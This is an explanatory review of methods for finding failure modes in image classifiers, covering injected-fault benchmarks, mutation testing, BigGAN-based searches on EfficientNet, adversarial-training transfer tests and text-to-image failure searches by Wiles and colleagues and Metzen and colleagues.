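The percentages in the last column measure something different from the others, so only the order is comparable. Discovery rates are also lower on COCO than on the drawings, even though Plumb and colleagues relaxed both thresholds from 80% to 50%.

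PlaneSpot is ahead of Domino on both kinds of injected fault but behind it on natural errors. This reversal may be chance, because the only statistically significant difference in the last column is between Domino and the random errors. But the order also changed between the two kinds of injected fault, with Spotlight doing better than Domino on drawings and much worse on photographs. Plumb and colleagues attribute this partly to Domino's use of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, which probably suits photographs better than drawings. In both drawings and photographs, failure modes were harder to find if there were more of them or if they were narrower. SpotCheck therefore seems more useful for learning what makes a fault hard to find than for choosing a method.

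### Benchmarks with known slices

Some researchers use datasets with a well-known weakness instead of making up a fault for each test. In Waterbirds, most land birds appear over land and most water birds over water, so networks tend to fail on the exceptions. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) tested a new method on this and three similar datasets. The method works with networks that first predict named concepts, such as the size of a bird, and then use them to predict the class. On one version of the Waterbirds network, it reached a Precision@10 of 0.83, compared with 0.62 for Domino. On a dataset of paired handwritten digits with two weaknesses the researchers had built in, the scores were 1.0 and 0.41.

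The method also returned slices that matched none of the known groups. One contained pairs of digits in which the network misread the right-hand 3 as a 2. Another contained land birds that the network misclassified as water birds after wrongly predicting "medium size", a feature of about 94% of water birds. These slices would matter most to a tester, but Konforti and colleagues could judge them only by inspection because the benchmark has no correct answer for them. The analysis also showed that the known fault, reliance on the background, does not fully explain the network's errors, since it classified about 80% of land birds over water correctly.

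Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, started from real errors instead. They ran five networks that locate or outline objects on about 12,000 photographs and collected the mistakes. Three experienced researchers sorted these into 42 failure modes, and annotators spent 1,500 hours checking which mistakes belonged to each. The faults are therefore not artificial, but they are limited to ones that three people could describe after looking at the errors. Finally, Zhang and colleagues replaced every prediction outside the 42 groups with the correct answer, so that methods would be scored only on those groups. This also removed any other failure modes that a method might have found in the original predictions.

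### When a miss counts against a method

Missing an injected fault is evidence against a method if injected faults are easy to detect, but that assumption needs checking in each case. In ordinary software, Andrews (2005) found that faults inserted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones.

One set of misses in the trojan experiments is clear evidence against one group of tools. Before testing the tools that synthesise images, Casper and colleagues tried 16 that mark the pixels behind a network's answer. They gave these tools images containing the pasted trigger and checked how well the marked pixels matched its position. Most of the tools struggled to beat a simple edge detector. The fault was strong and the testers had supplied images that plainly showed the trigger, so it is hard to see how the tools would do better with an unknown fault.

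None of the nine synthesis tools let people reliably identify the style triggers, although the triggers worked at least 82% of the time. But some of the tools produce small patches, while a change of style affects the whole image. A tester who cares about stray objects in photographs could reasonably use a tool that misses jaguar-coat styles. Casper and colleagues doubt that failing their benchmark is strong evidence that a tool has no value.

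Missing an injected fault is strong evidence against a method if the classifier has demonstrably learned the fault and the method is meant to find faults of that kind. Casper and colleagues measured how often each trigger worked, which showed that their classifier had learned the faults. The BigGAN tests left it uncertain whether the classifier had learned the low-scoring faults.

### Artificial bugs in ordinary software

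Software engineers faced the same problem long before anyone tested image classifiers. To judge a set of tests, they make many copies of a program, each with one small artificial error, such as "less than" changed to "less than or equal to". They call these copies mutants and count how many the tests detect. The practice assumes that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so real bugs are small slips, and that tests which catch simple errors will also catch more complicated ones.

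*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) tested whether injected faults, called mutants, can stand in for real ones. The study used 357 real faults from five open-source programs, which had 321,000 lines of code in total, and ran both developer-written and automatically generated tests. It found a statistically significant correlation between detecting mutants and detecting real faults. The correlation held independently of code coverage, the share of the program that the tests run. Coverage could otherwise have explained the correlation, because tests that run more of a program tend to detect more errors of every kind.

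The result is good evidence that artificial faults can stand in for real ones, but it does not by itself show that the same holds for trained networks. A shortcut differs from a slip in a nearly correct program because the training program may contain no error at all. The network relies on the flower because doing so worked on the photographs it was trained on. Dunn and colleagues also point out that the individual numbers in a network need not mean anything to a person, which makes it difficult even to say what the fault is. Researchers make mutants of networks by altering either the training or the finished network, and use them as substitutes for real faults. According to *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), nobody had previously examined systematically how well these mutants represent real faults.

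To repeat the 2014 study for image classifiers, researchers would need a few hundred natural faults that other people had already found and confirmed. They would then check whether the methods that find more injected faults also find more natural ones. Johnson and colleagues come closest, but they used only two methods and one network, too few to establish a correlation.

### What evidence of a natural fault would need

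Without an injected fault to compare with, a tester has to establish several things that a benchmark supplies, starting with the correct label. In SpotCheck, the program that draws a test image determines whether it contains a square, so the label is already known. With photographs and generated images, someone has to check.

The failures must also form a pattern that holds for new images, not just look alike. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly labels 90% of images of zebras with people. A method that returns only the other 10% would make the classifier seem to fail on all such images. Johnson and colleagues found this problem in practice. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images in a slice were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of slices from the two methods. The three people who saw each slice all gave equivalent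 descriptions for only a quarter of the slices. The remedy is to choose new images that fit the description, without looking at the classifier's answers, and compare the error rate on them with that of the class. The pattern need not have an everyday name, as long as somebody can pick out the images that fit it.

Finally, there should be some evidence of the cause. Li and colleagues also ran their agent on unmodified networks. It reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Scores on newly generated images were higher with the feature than without it. This is better evidence than a group of similar errors, because the tester chose the feature before seeing the scores. But a generated teacher in a classroom may also stand differently, wear different clothes or be next to a blackboard,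 and any of these could raise the score. Changing only the background behind the same teacher would isolate the background's effect.

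## Testing an unmodified EfficientNet with the same method

After testing classifiers with injected faults, Dunn and colleagues ran the same search on an unmodified classifier, EfficientNet-B4 with Noisy Student training. They kept the same eight pairs of classes so that readers could compare the images directly, and obtained at least 200 failing images for each pair. For example, the search took generated images of palaces that EfficientNet had labelled correctly and altered them until the label changed to "castle".

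This time there was no known fault to look for, and the researchers did not find one they could name. They report that the failures did not fit the simple form "uses an irrelevant feature, such as the sky, to tell the two classes apart". A few of the failures are also debatable because the two classes overlap. A coffee mug is a kind of cup, and a monitor has a screen.

### Failures without a description

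Dunn and colleagues conclude that EfficientNet relies on unintelligible features, as their argument about training predicts. Their examples of features that a network could compute but nobody would name are the green value of the 63,099th pixel and a filter's strongest response within some region of the picture. They cite adversarial examples and earlier experiments as evidence that networks use such features. Adversarial examples show that networks respond to patterns people can't see, and the experiments suggested that networks rely more on texture than on shape.

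The evidence about texture now looks weaker. It came from pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of clocks. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the texture also filled the background, which gave it an advantage. They removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs in 16 broad categories and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. An EfficientNet kept 89% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away much of the texture, and 87% when they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6 by 6 grid, it kept only 24%, while people kept 76%.

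Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the shapes of an object's parts. Many parts have names, such as a turret or an ear, so some of the features may be less alien than Dunn and colleagues suggest. But shuffling also adds straight edges that may cause errors, and the EfficientNet that Burgert and colleagues tested may differ from the one in the 2021 study.

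The search method also makes the failures hard to interpret. Dunn and colleagues altered only the first six layers of BigGAN because those layers encode features that people can recognise. This seems slightly at odds with the conclusion that the classifier uses features that people can't recognise. The two are compatible because BigGAN's later layers redraw the fine detail to fit the new layout. A person comparing the pictures might notice a wider roof while the classifier responds to the new stonework.

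The limit on the size of the perturbation adds to the problem. It is an ℓ2 limit, so changing one activation by 10 uses as much of the allowance as changing 100 activations by 1 each. Many small changes can therefore fit within the limit, and nothing in the search favors altering one thing and leaving the rest alone.

Researchers who study counterfactual explanations, altered pictures meant to show why a classifier gave its answer, try to avoid such mixtures. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends that each altered picture ideally change a single concept, and that several alterations of the same seed together reveal everything the classifier uses. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) scores how close an alteration comes to changing a single concept. A separate network turns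 the original and altered pictures into lists of numbers, and the score is higher if the difference is concentrated in a few of them. In the paper's tests on faces, two existing methods changed most of the classifier's answers through faint alterations, which explain little to a person.

In the same paper, however, when a classifier relied on two cues and only one was altered, the other still indicated the original class, and the classifier's answer changed about half the time. A search that changes one concept at a time could therefore miss faults that the BigGAN search exposes by changing several things together.

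The description may be missing because the feature is unintelligible, or because it has a name but is hard to pick out among the other changes. There may also be no single feature, only a different combination of features in each picture. Dunn and colleagues don't report asking other people to describe the failures or sorting the pictures into groups, either of which might have helped to decide between these explanations.

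The 200 failures show that EfficientNet's answers can change when a picture changes in ways that most people would consider irrelevant to its class. This is a real weakness, but it doesn't establish a failure mode, because nobody has described what the images have in common. Nor can the failures supply an error rate, because the search stops only when the classifier fails. In their 2020 experiments, when the search could alter every layer, Dunn and colleagues found a suitable perturbation for more than 80% of the starting images with each of the four classifiers they tested. A tester could therefore expect to find 200 failures in almost any classifier, and can't use them to predict which photographs EfficientNet will get wrong.

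The researchers acknowledge part of this difficulty when they write that developers can't easily link a failure to a change in the training data or program that would fix it.

### Pixel distances and the transfer test

Even without a description, the failures might expose something that older methods miss. Dunn and colleagues first measured how far the altered pictures were from their seeds. In all 1,000 cases the distance was well above the usual limits for pixel changes, so a search that respects those limits could not have produced these pictures. Many of the ℓ∞ distances were close to 1, the largest possible value, because at least one pixel had usually changed completely.

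Two very different images can expose the same fault, so the researchers tested whether adversarial training would fix both kinds of failure. They took two adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks, one trained against ℓ2 changes and the other against ℓ∞ changes, and tested them on images made to cause failures in EfficientNet and in an ordinary ResNet-50. The table shows how often each robust network gave the correct label.

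| Failing images made for | Method | ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 | ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | Pixel changes | 56% | 53% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | BigGAN | 27% | 24% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Pixel changes | 36% | 32% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | BigGAN | 25% | 22% |

The robust networks did much worse on the BigGAN images made for EfficientNet than on the other kind of image. Dunn and colleagues conclude that the two methods exposed different faults, because the networks should have done about equally well on both kinds if the faults were the same.

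The table lacks several baselines needed to support that conclusion. The robust networks score only 58% and 55% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and 56% and 53% on the pixel tests, so the pixel changes seem to have barely reduced their accuracy. Adversarial training may be the reason, but a pattern designed for one network often has less effect on a network of another design, even if that network isn't robust. Testing an ordinary ResNet-50 on the same images would separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such result.

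The ResNet-50 rows are closer to a before-and-after comparison of the repair, because the networks share a design. Their gaps are 11 and 10 points, compared with 29 for EfficientNet. Dunn and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to the shared design, which they say lets failures carry over more easily. If they are right, the difference in design probably accounts for part of EfficientNet's larger gap. The robust networks also scored 36% and 32% on pixel changes made for another network, about the same as the 35% and 30% they scored when attacked directly. This is strange, because one would expect changes made for another network to do less damage.

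The main number missing from the BigGAN rows is the robust networks' accuracy on the unaltered seeds. It could be higher than 58%, because the search kept only seeds that EfficientNet labelled correctly, and these are probably easier than average. It could also be lower, because generated pictures can be harder to classify than photographs. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that ImageNet classifiers were significantly less accurate on Stable Diffusion pictures, even without the changes under test. BigGAN was trained on ImageNet itself, so its pictures may cause a smaller drop.

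Some of the altered pictures had also changed class, so the test would sometimes count a right answer as wrong. Dunn and colleagues rely on their earlier estimate that about 80% keep the seed's label. Suppose the robust network would label 58% of the seeds correctly and that 20% of the altered pictures had changed class. A network that the changes did not affect at all would then score about

0.8 × 58% ≈ 46%

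The observed 27% is well below this, so there would still be a real effect to explain. But if the network could label only 40% of the seeds correctly, the expected score would be 32%, and most of the apparent damage would disappear.

The 80% estimate may not apply either. Riccio and Tonella independently checked the same method on another ImageNet classifier and found that all 20 altered pictures of pizza still showed pizza. With handwritten digits, only 54% of the valid pictures kept their label. The share of pictures that keep their label evidently depends on the classes, and similar pairs such as castle and palace are presumably easier to confuse than pizza and the class the classifier mistook it for.

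### A weakness that adversarial training may have added

The transfer test also assumes that adversarial training removes one fault and changes nothing else. The 2020 experiments by Dunn and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. The researchers chose the wrong class at random, so the search might have to make a classifier call a Pomeranian dog a red king crab. They recorded how large a perturbation this took, while people checked whether the picture still showed its original class. A larger perturbation means that the classifier was harder to fool.

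| Classifier | All 18 layers | First six (coarse) | Middle six | Last six (fine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

Adversarial training made the networks much more resistant to fine changes but much less resistant to coarse ones. The researchers suggest that these networks learned to ignore fine features and so relied more on coarse ones, including some that are merely correlated with a class.

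The perturbation sizes are rough because the search does not reliably find the smallest one. Altering only the middle six layers was enough to fool EfficientNet at size 22, but with all 18 layers available, the search used a perturbation of size 36. A threefold difference in the first six layers is still unlikely to be an artefact of the search.

This suggests another explanation for the transfer results. The robust networks may fail on the BigGAN images because of their own weakness to coarse changes, regardless of what is wrong with EfficientNet. In the 2020 experiments, a coarse perturbation that fooled EfficientNet was on average about three times as large as one that could fool a robust network. The smaller perturbations were tailored to the robust networks, but a change three times the size might well disturb those networks without tailoring. In that case, a single fault could have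 caused both kinds of failure in EfficientNet, and adversarial training could have removed that fault while introducing a different one.

The robust networks' wrong answers might help to distinguish these explanations, but Dunn and colleagues report only the accuracies. If the networks also labelled the altered palaces "castle", that would suggest they shared a fault with EfficientNet. Answers scattered over many classes would make a general difficulty with coarse changes more likely.

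Other researchers have also found that adversarial training can increase reliance on coarse features. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten trained with an ℓ2 limit on pixel changes and ten with an ℓ∞ limit. The test pictures showed objects on new backgrounds, taken from other pictures of either the same class or a random class. Nine of the ℓ2-trained networks and five of the ℓ∞-trained ones lost more accuracy from the random backgrounds than an ordinary network did. One ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version. These are shares of each network's own accuracy, so a lower starting point does not by itself explain the difference.

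They also offer a mathematical reason, using a simple model that predicts a number Y by multiplying each feature in a list X by a weight and adding up the results. Write θ for the list of weights and ⟨X, θ⟩ for the prediction. If an attacker can change the features by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε, the largest error the attacker can cause is

|Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖₂

The first part is the ordinary error, and the second grows with the ℓ2 size of the weights. Suppose one feature describes the object, and three background features always equal it. A model that uses only the object feature has weights 1, 0, 0, 0, with size 1. A model that gives each feature a weight of ¼ makes the same predictions, but its weights have size ½, so the attacker can do half as much damage. Adversarial training therefore favours the model that also uses the background.

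With an ℓ∞ limit, the second part becomes ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1 for both models, so using the background helps only if the background features vary over a larger range than the object features. This matches the weaker results Moayeri and colleagues found for ℓ∞ training. It fits the 2020 figures less well, since the ℓ∞-trained network there was at least as easy to fool with coarse changes as the ℓ2-trained one.

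The effect also varies between datasets. *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (2021) used another type of generative model to alter small pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. Networks trained against pixel changes were more likely to lose a lot of accuracy than ordinary networks. With handwritten digits, however, Dunn and colleagues found that adversarial training did not affect resistance to coarse changes. They thought this was because the pictures are simple and have few coarse features to vary.

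### Training on the failures

A stronger way to compare two kinds of failure is to train one network on each kind and test both networks on both kinds. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, using photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms, from the LSUN dataset. They generated images with StyleGAN, a GAN with separate controls for style and random detail, and adjusted these controls until the classifier failed, usually within ten steps. They trained the classifier on equal numbers of ordinary images and images that made it fail.

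| Training | Ordinary photographs | GAN-made failures | Pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 0.0% | not reported |
| On GAN-made failures | 89.5% | 78.4% | 39.4% |
| Against pixel changes | 81.2% | 6.3% | 56.7% |

These results support Dunn and colleagues' conclusion better than their own transfer test does. The network trained against pixel changes still labelled 81.2% of ordinary photographs correctly, so general weakness can't explain its 6.3% accuracy on the GAN-made failures. Changes to the images' correct labels can't explain it either, because people's majority votes matched the intended label for about 99% of the altered images.

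But the faults seem to overlap partly. A network trained on GAN-made failures reached 39.4% accuracy under a pixel attack it had not trained against. Some overlap is expected, because StyleGAN altered both fine detail and coarse features, whereas the 2021 search began with only coarse features. A ten-class scene classifier is also a much easier case than EfficientNet with 1,000 classes.

Poursaeed and colleagues never had to describe what was wrong with the classifier, so failures can be useful for repair even without a description, at least against more failures of the same kind. The benefit for real photographs was small, at 0.6 percentage points on the scenes. In a separate test, a classifier trained to distinguish cars from cats improved from 91.4% to 92.0% on ImageNet photographs. Perhaps the failures that StyleGAN exposed are rare in ordinary photographs, or perhaps training on generated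 pictures only partly carries over to real ones.

More recent methods try to keep track of what they are repairing or testing. *SafeFix* (2025) generates pictures of rare cases on which a classifier fails, checks them and adds them to the original training set. Its experiments use a ten-class version of ImageNet. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) searches for natural-sounding changes to a picture's caption that make a model fail. A text-to-image model draws each new caption, and an object detector checks that the original object is still there. Each failure comes with a sentence describing the intended change, although the picture may differ in other ways. Neither work examines the EfficientNet failures. Searching through captions would also exclude changes that are hard to put into words, which Dunn and colleagues think matter most.

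## Searching for failures of a ResNet-50 with text-to-image models

In 2022, Wiles and colleagues published a method that searches through captions for classifier failures. They revised the paper in 2023 and tested the method mainly on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The search misses failures that nobody can put into words, but every failure it finds comes with a description, and a tester can measure the error rate by generating more pictures that fit the description. The EfficientNet failures had neither a description nor an error rate.

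A caption z describes a failure mode if the classifier's error rate is higher on images of a class that match z than on images of the class as a whole. Neither rate can be measured over all possible images, so Wiles and colleagues estimate both by generating images of the class with Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, with and without the caption in the prompt. A second model, Flamingo, generates the captions. This search requires only the classifier's predictions, whereas the search with BigGAN also required the classifier's weights.

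### From a failing picture to a caption

The search starts from a plain prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", which a program builds from the class name and its parent in WordNet. Imagen generates many pictures from this prompt, and the program keeps those for which the classifier's three most confident labels include neither the right class nor a close relative in WordNet. The share of pictures that meet this criterion is the baseline failure rate.

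The program then sorts the misclassified pictures by their wrong label and groups the ones that another network represents similarly. This clustering is optional but saves a lot of computation. A bad cluster may hide a failure mode by leading to a useless caption, but it can't create a false one, because the program tests every caption on new pictures.

Flamingo describes the pictures in each cluster. Wiles and colleagues first show it three photographs (of penguins, a celebrity and some kittens) with descriptions they wrote, so that it will write short sentences about the subject, its position and the background. Each caption has to start with the plain prompt, so it always includes the correct class. The program then builds one caption per cluster, adding at each step the sentence that best fits all the pictures in that cluster.

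For one group of flies, the caption added that the background was blurred and green, that the fly was in focus, and that it was on a yellow flower. Any or none of these details might explain the errors, so Imagen generates new images from the caption, and the program compares their failure rate with the baseline. To shorten a successful caption, the program adds each sentence separately to the plain prompt, then drops adjectives from the most promising one. For the flies, this left "it is on a flower".

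### Flies, crayfish and Persian cats

Wiles and colleagues chose three classes at random and picked one wrong label to track for each. They generated pictures from each prompt until the ResNet-50 had assigned that label to 20 of them.

| Prompt | All failures | Tracked label | Rate of that label | Pictures generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 0.48% | Bee | 0.0014% | 1.4 million |
| Fly, "it is on a flower" | 4.11% | Bee | 0.72% | 2,800 |
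| Crayfish | 0.93% | Chainlink fence | 0.00047% | 4.3 million |
| Crayfish, "it is in a net" | 6.31% | Chainlink fence | 1.73% | 1,200 |
| Persian cat | 0.11% | Snow leopard | 0.00022% | 9.1 million |
| Persian cat, "the background is green" | 0.64% | Snow leopard | 0.0032% | 625,000 |

The rate of "bee" predictions rises 497-fold (calculated from the unrounded rates), and the rate of "chainlink fence" predictions rises 3,721-fold. These multiples are so large because the baselines are tiny. Without the flower, the classifier labels about 14 in a million flies "bee". With the flower, it does so for about one in 139, so more than 99% of the flies on flowers still don't get that label. "Bee" makes up only about 18% of the failures on these pictures. For Persian cats, the rate is even lower, at 32 in a million after a 14-fold rise. At baseline, 87% of the failures on Persian cats are "lynx"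 predictions.

The multiple also depends on how often the plain prompt happens to produce the feature. Suppose a share s of the pictures made from the plain prompt already show a fly on a flower, and the classifier calls a share r of such pictures bees. The baseline rate b is then at least s × r, so

r / b ≤ 1 / s

If a tenth of the plain pictures showed a flower, the rise could be at most tenfold. A 497-fold rise implies that Imagen puts a fly on a flower in at most about one plain picture in 500, assuming the classifier treats those pictures like the ones made with the longer prompt. People surely photograph flies on flowers more often than that, so the same fault would give a much smaller multiple on real photographs, and the absolute rate of 0.72% is the more useful number.

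Chance is a smaller concern. Each rate is based on only 20 tracked errors, so the true multiple for the flies could be anywhere from roughly 270 to 920, but that whole range is far above 1. Wiles and colleagues also repeated the fly and crayfish measurements ten times each on new pictures, and the differences were statistically significant (p = 0.00015 for the flies and 0.00006 for the crayfish). The flower and the net clearly raise the rate of these errors in pictures made by Imagen.

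### Other generators and real photographs

A failure mode that occurred only on Imagen's pictures would matter little, so Wiles and colleagues repeated the test with DALL-E 2, another text-to-image model, and with photographs from Google Image Search, using 30 pictures for each prompt or search.

| Source of pictures | "Bee" for flies, without and with flower | "Chainlink fence" for crayfish, without and with net |
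|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 and 9 of 30 | 0 and 4 of 30 |
| Google photographs | 0 and 2 of 30 | 0 and 4 of 30 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the added feature made no difference. It is about 0.002 for DALL-E 2's flies, which is strong evidence. For the photographs, it is 0.49 for flies, with two of 30 classified as bees, and 0.11 for crayfish. The photograph results are consistent with the failure modes being real but are weak evidence on their own.

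With Stable Diffusion, total failures rose from 4 to 16 for crayfish (p ≈ 0.002) but only from 1 to 2 for flies. The rates also differ greatly between generators. The classifier labelled DALL-E 2's flies on flowers "bee" 30% of the time, about 40 times as often as Imagen's. The two counts use different criteria, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because the repeated Imagen runs counted only the top label and still gave 0.58%. DALL-E 2's flies may have been harder to recognise, or some may actually have been bees. Either way, a failure rate measured on one generator's pictures is a poor estimate of the rate on another's, and presumably on photographs.

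Wiles and colleagues also ran the search on 36 more pairs of classes, counting only the top label. The rate of the tracked error rose in every case, by a factor of between 2 and 2,264. Some of these errors are debatable. The classifier called a white apron a lab coat and a lighter with a flame a candle, and it mistook an airliner for a minibus when seats were in the foreground, as they would be in a picture of the cabin.

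For each prompt, they then downloaded the first 100 photographs that Google returned and tested five ResNet-50 networks on them. The share of robins labelled "hummingbird" rose from 1.1% to 10.3% when the caption said the bird was flying. With 100 photographs per prompt, chance would produce a difference this large about 1% of the time. This is the study's best evidence from photographs, but it is also one of the most favourable of 36 results.

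The classifier made the tracked error on photographs for only six of the 36 pairs. For the other 30, it never made the error, with or without the added words. Wiles and colleagues suggest that 100 photographs were too few. That is reasonable for rare errors, but eight of the 30 pairs had error rates above 5% on Imagen's pictures. At a 5% rate, a set of 100 photographs would have less than a 1% chance of containing no errors. The highest rate was for a white envelope with a red dot, which the classifier called a ping-pong ball in 75% of Imagen's pictures. Either the classifier fails on Imagen's pictures in a way that it does not on photographs, or the photographs did not fit the caption. The second explanation seems likely for something as odd as the envelope, since a program downloaded the photographs automatically.

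### When the generator draws the wrong thing

Each image's label comes from its prompt, so if Imagen draws a bee when asked for a fly, the classifier's correct answer of "bee" counts as a failure. Wiles and colleagues report that Imagen draws the wrong kind of object 1.45% of the time. That is higher than all three baseline failure rates, which at first seems impossible, because nearly all of the wrongly drawn images should have counted as failures.

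The 1.45% and the baseline rates come from different measurements. Wiles and colleagues generated ten pictures for each of 200 classes and checked what they showed. Of the 2,000 pictures, 3.95% showed the wrong class, and 1.45%, or 29 pictures, showed something from a different WordNet family. Imagen consistently drew one class, the porcupine, incorrectly, which could account for up to ten of the 29. The baseline rates each concern a single class and count disagreements between the classifier and the prompt. The figures are therefore consistent, and Imagen was probably more reliable on flies, crayfish and Persian cats than on the average class. Even so, most of the 0.48% of fly pictures that failed at baseline could have been Imagen's mistakes.

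Longer prompts make such mistakes more likely. Given a prompt for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side, Imagen generated a lemon with no saltshaker. If one in 139 of its images of "a fly on a flower" actually showed a bee, that alone would account for the entire 0.72%.

Tests of other classifiers suggest that few of these pictures really showed bees. Wiles and colleagues repeated the fly experiment with two vision transformers, a newer type of network that divides a picture into patches and compares them. The more accurate one, ViT-B/8, labelled only 0.0027% of the flies on flowers as "bee", compared with 0.72% for the ResNet-50. If 0.72% of the pictures had shown bees, ViT-B/8 should have recognised most of them, although the rule about the top three labels could hide some if "fly" came second or third. So most of the ResNet-50's errors here are probably its own. Both vision transformers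 showed the same pattern, with rises of 114-fold and 13.5-fold, but the failure was more than 250 times rarer in ViT-B/8 than in the ResNet-50.

Looking at the 20 pictures behind each rate would be a more direct check. Wiles and colleagues print a few of them but don't report how many of each 20 showed the right animal.

### Two datasets of failures

To collect failures in bulk, Wiles and colleagues started from ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 real photographs that other researchers had chosen because a classifier got them wrong. Flamingo captioned each photograph in at most two sentences. Imagen generated up to 1,000 images from each caption, and the program kept a limited number that a particular classifier misclassified. This produced 12,332 failures for a ResNet-50 and 9,536 for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16.

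They then retrained each network from a different random starting point. The retrained ResNet-50 failed on 78% of the first set, and the retrained vision transformer failed on 77% of the second. About a fifth of the failures therefore depended on the random starting point. Three networks with extra training data failed on 39% to 53% of the first set and 50% to 61% of the second.

Wiles and colleagues take this as evidence that the failures are general. But pictures of the wrong object would also appear to fool many classifiers, because any accurate classifier disagrees with a wrong label. Keeping only the failures also raises the proportion of such pictures. If Imagen draws the wrong object in 1.45% of pictures and the classifier errs on 3% of the rest, about a third of the kept pictures have a wrong label. The true share depends on how often the classifier errs, and nobody has reported it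 for these sets. The transfer rates are best read as upper limits on the share of failures that are real and shared across classifiers.

Wiles and colleagues also looked for causes by finding the training photographs that a vision transformer represented most similarly to a misclassified picture. The transformer had labelled a mushroom "snail", and the ten nearest training photographs were all of snails and shared features with the picture, such as a human hand. The nearest photographs of mushrooms had no hands. For a flagpole labelled "ski", the nearest photographs were ski pictures with snow and blue sky. This suggests that the model used such features as a shortcut, but similarity in a network's representation does not prove that the hand or the snow changed the answer.

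Training on the failures worked about as well as it had with StyleGAN. When 5% of each training batch came from the second set, a vision transformer's accuracy on failures held out from that set rose from 5.6% to 88.1%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 82.6% to 82.1%.

### What the search misses

The search can show that a failure mode exists but can't show that a classifier has none. It starts from errors on plain prompts, so it tends to miss anything that Imagen rarely generates unless prompted. For Persian cats, the automatic search found the green background. Wiles and colleagues then tried snow by hand, an obvious guess, and the rate of "snow leopard" predictions was five times as high, at 0.016%, while the total failure rate reached 8.15%.

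Imagen's biases also affect which failures the search finds. About one crayfish in 10,000 is blue in nature, but 9% of Imagen's were, so the search will find failures involving blue crayfish more easily than their importance warrants. Imagen's plain pictures also seem too easy to classify. The ResNet-50 failed on 0.11% of the Persian cats, 0.48% of the flies and 0.93% of the crayfish, compared with 16%, 8% and 18% on ImageNet's photographs. Wrong labels in ImageNet may account for part of this gap, and Wiles and colleagues also think Imagen generates typical, conservative examples.

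Captions also lose information. The classifier labelled one picture of a crayfish as a chainlink fence for a reason obvious to anyone who saw it, but Flamingo's caption described only the animal's colour, antennae and pose. New pictures generated from that caption would not reproduce the failure. Some features are also hard for people to describe.

Wiles and colleagues presented the search as a proof of concept and expected it to improve as generators did. Later evidence on this is mixed. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers only on pictures from text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025, then tested them on real photographs. The classifiers' accuracy fell steadily as the generators got newer, although the newer generators' pictures looked better and matched the prompts more closely. The researchers conclude that newer generators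 produce a narrower range of attractive pictures. A search that relies on plain prompts for variety could therefore get worse with a newer generator.

### Listing the prompts in advance

One way to get more varied images is to vary the prompts. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) first used Stable Diffusion to generate 40,000 pictures with the plain prompt "a car", and CLIP to sort them into 100 combinations of colour, background and type of car. At least one combination made up less than one in 10,000 pictures. When the prompts named each combination equally often, every combination made up at least one in 200.

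Their method, PromptAttack, fills in a prompt template. For minivans, the tester lists 4 viewpoints, 4 sizes, 13 colours, 6 kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds, which gives 18,720 possible prompts. PromptAttack tries only 1,230 of them, chosen so that every combination of values for any three of the five features appears at least once. Software testers have long used this technique, called combinatorial testing. Stable Diffusion makes 16 pictures for each prompt, or about 20,000 in total. More than 15 million were used for the six rows on flies, crayfish and cats.

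For each prompt, the program calculates

R(z) = median of (1 − f_y(x))

where f_y(x) is the classifier's confidence in the right class, here "minivan", for picture x. The prompts with the highest R are the candidate failure modes. The median protects against a few badly drawn pictures, because an average would let two or three of the 16 raise the score a lot. To look for a particular wrong label, the program takes the median confidence in that label instead.

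Metzen and colleagues tested five ImageNet classifiers. One of the strongest failures came from pictures generated with a prompt for a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. VGG16 labelled 25% of these pictures "snowplow", and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 did so for 30% (300 of 1,000). Changing only one feature did not cause the error in ViT-B/16. Metzen and colleagues attribute the error to snowplows more often being orange and in snow, and to the rear view hiding whether there is a plough. ConvNeXt-B, a more recent network, made the error on only 1% of the same pictures, which suggests that most of them do show minivans. Using a different generator, Wiles and colleagues had earlier found that snow raised the rate of jeeps labelled "snowplow" from 0.3% to 18%.

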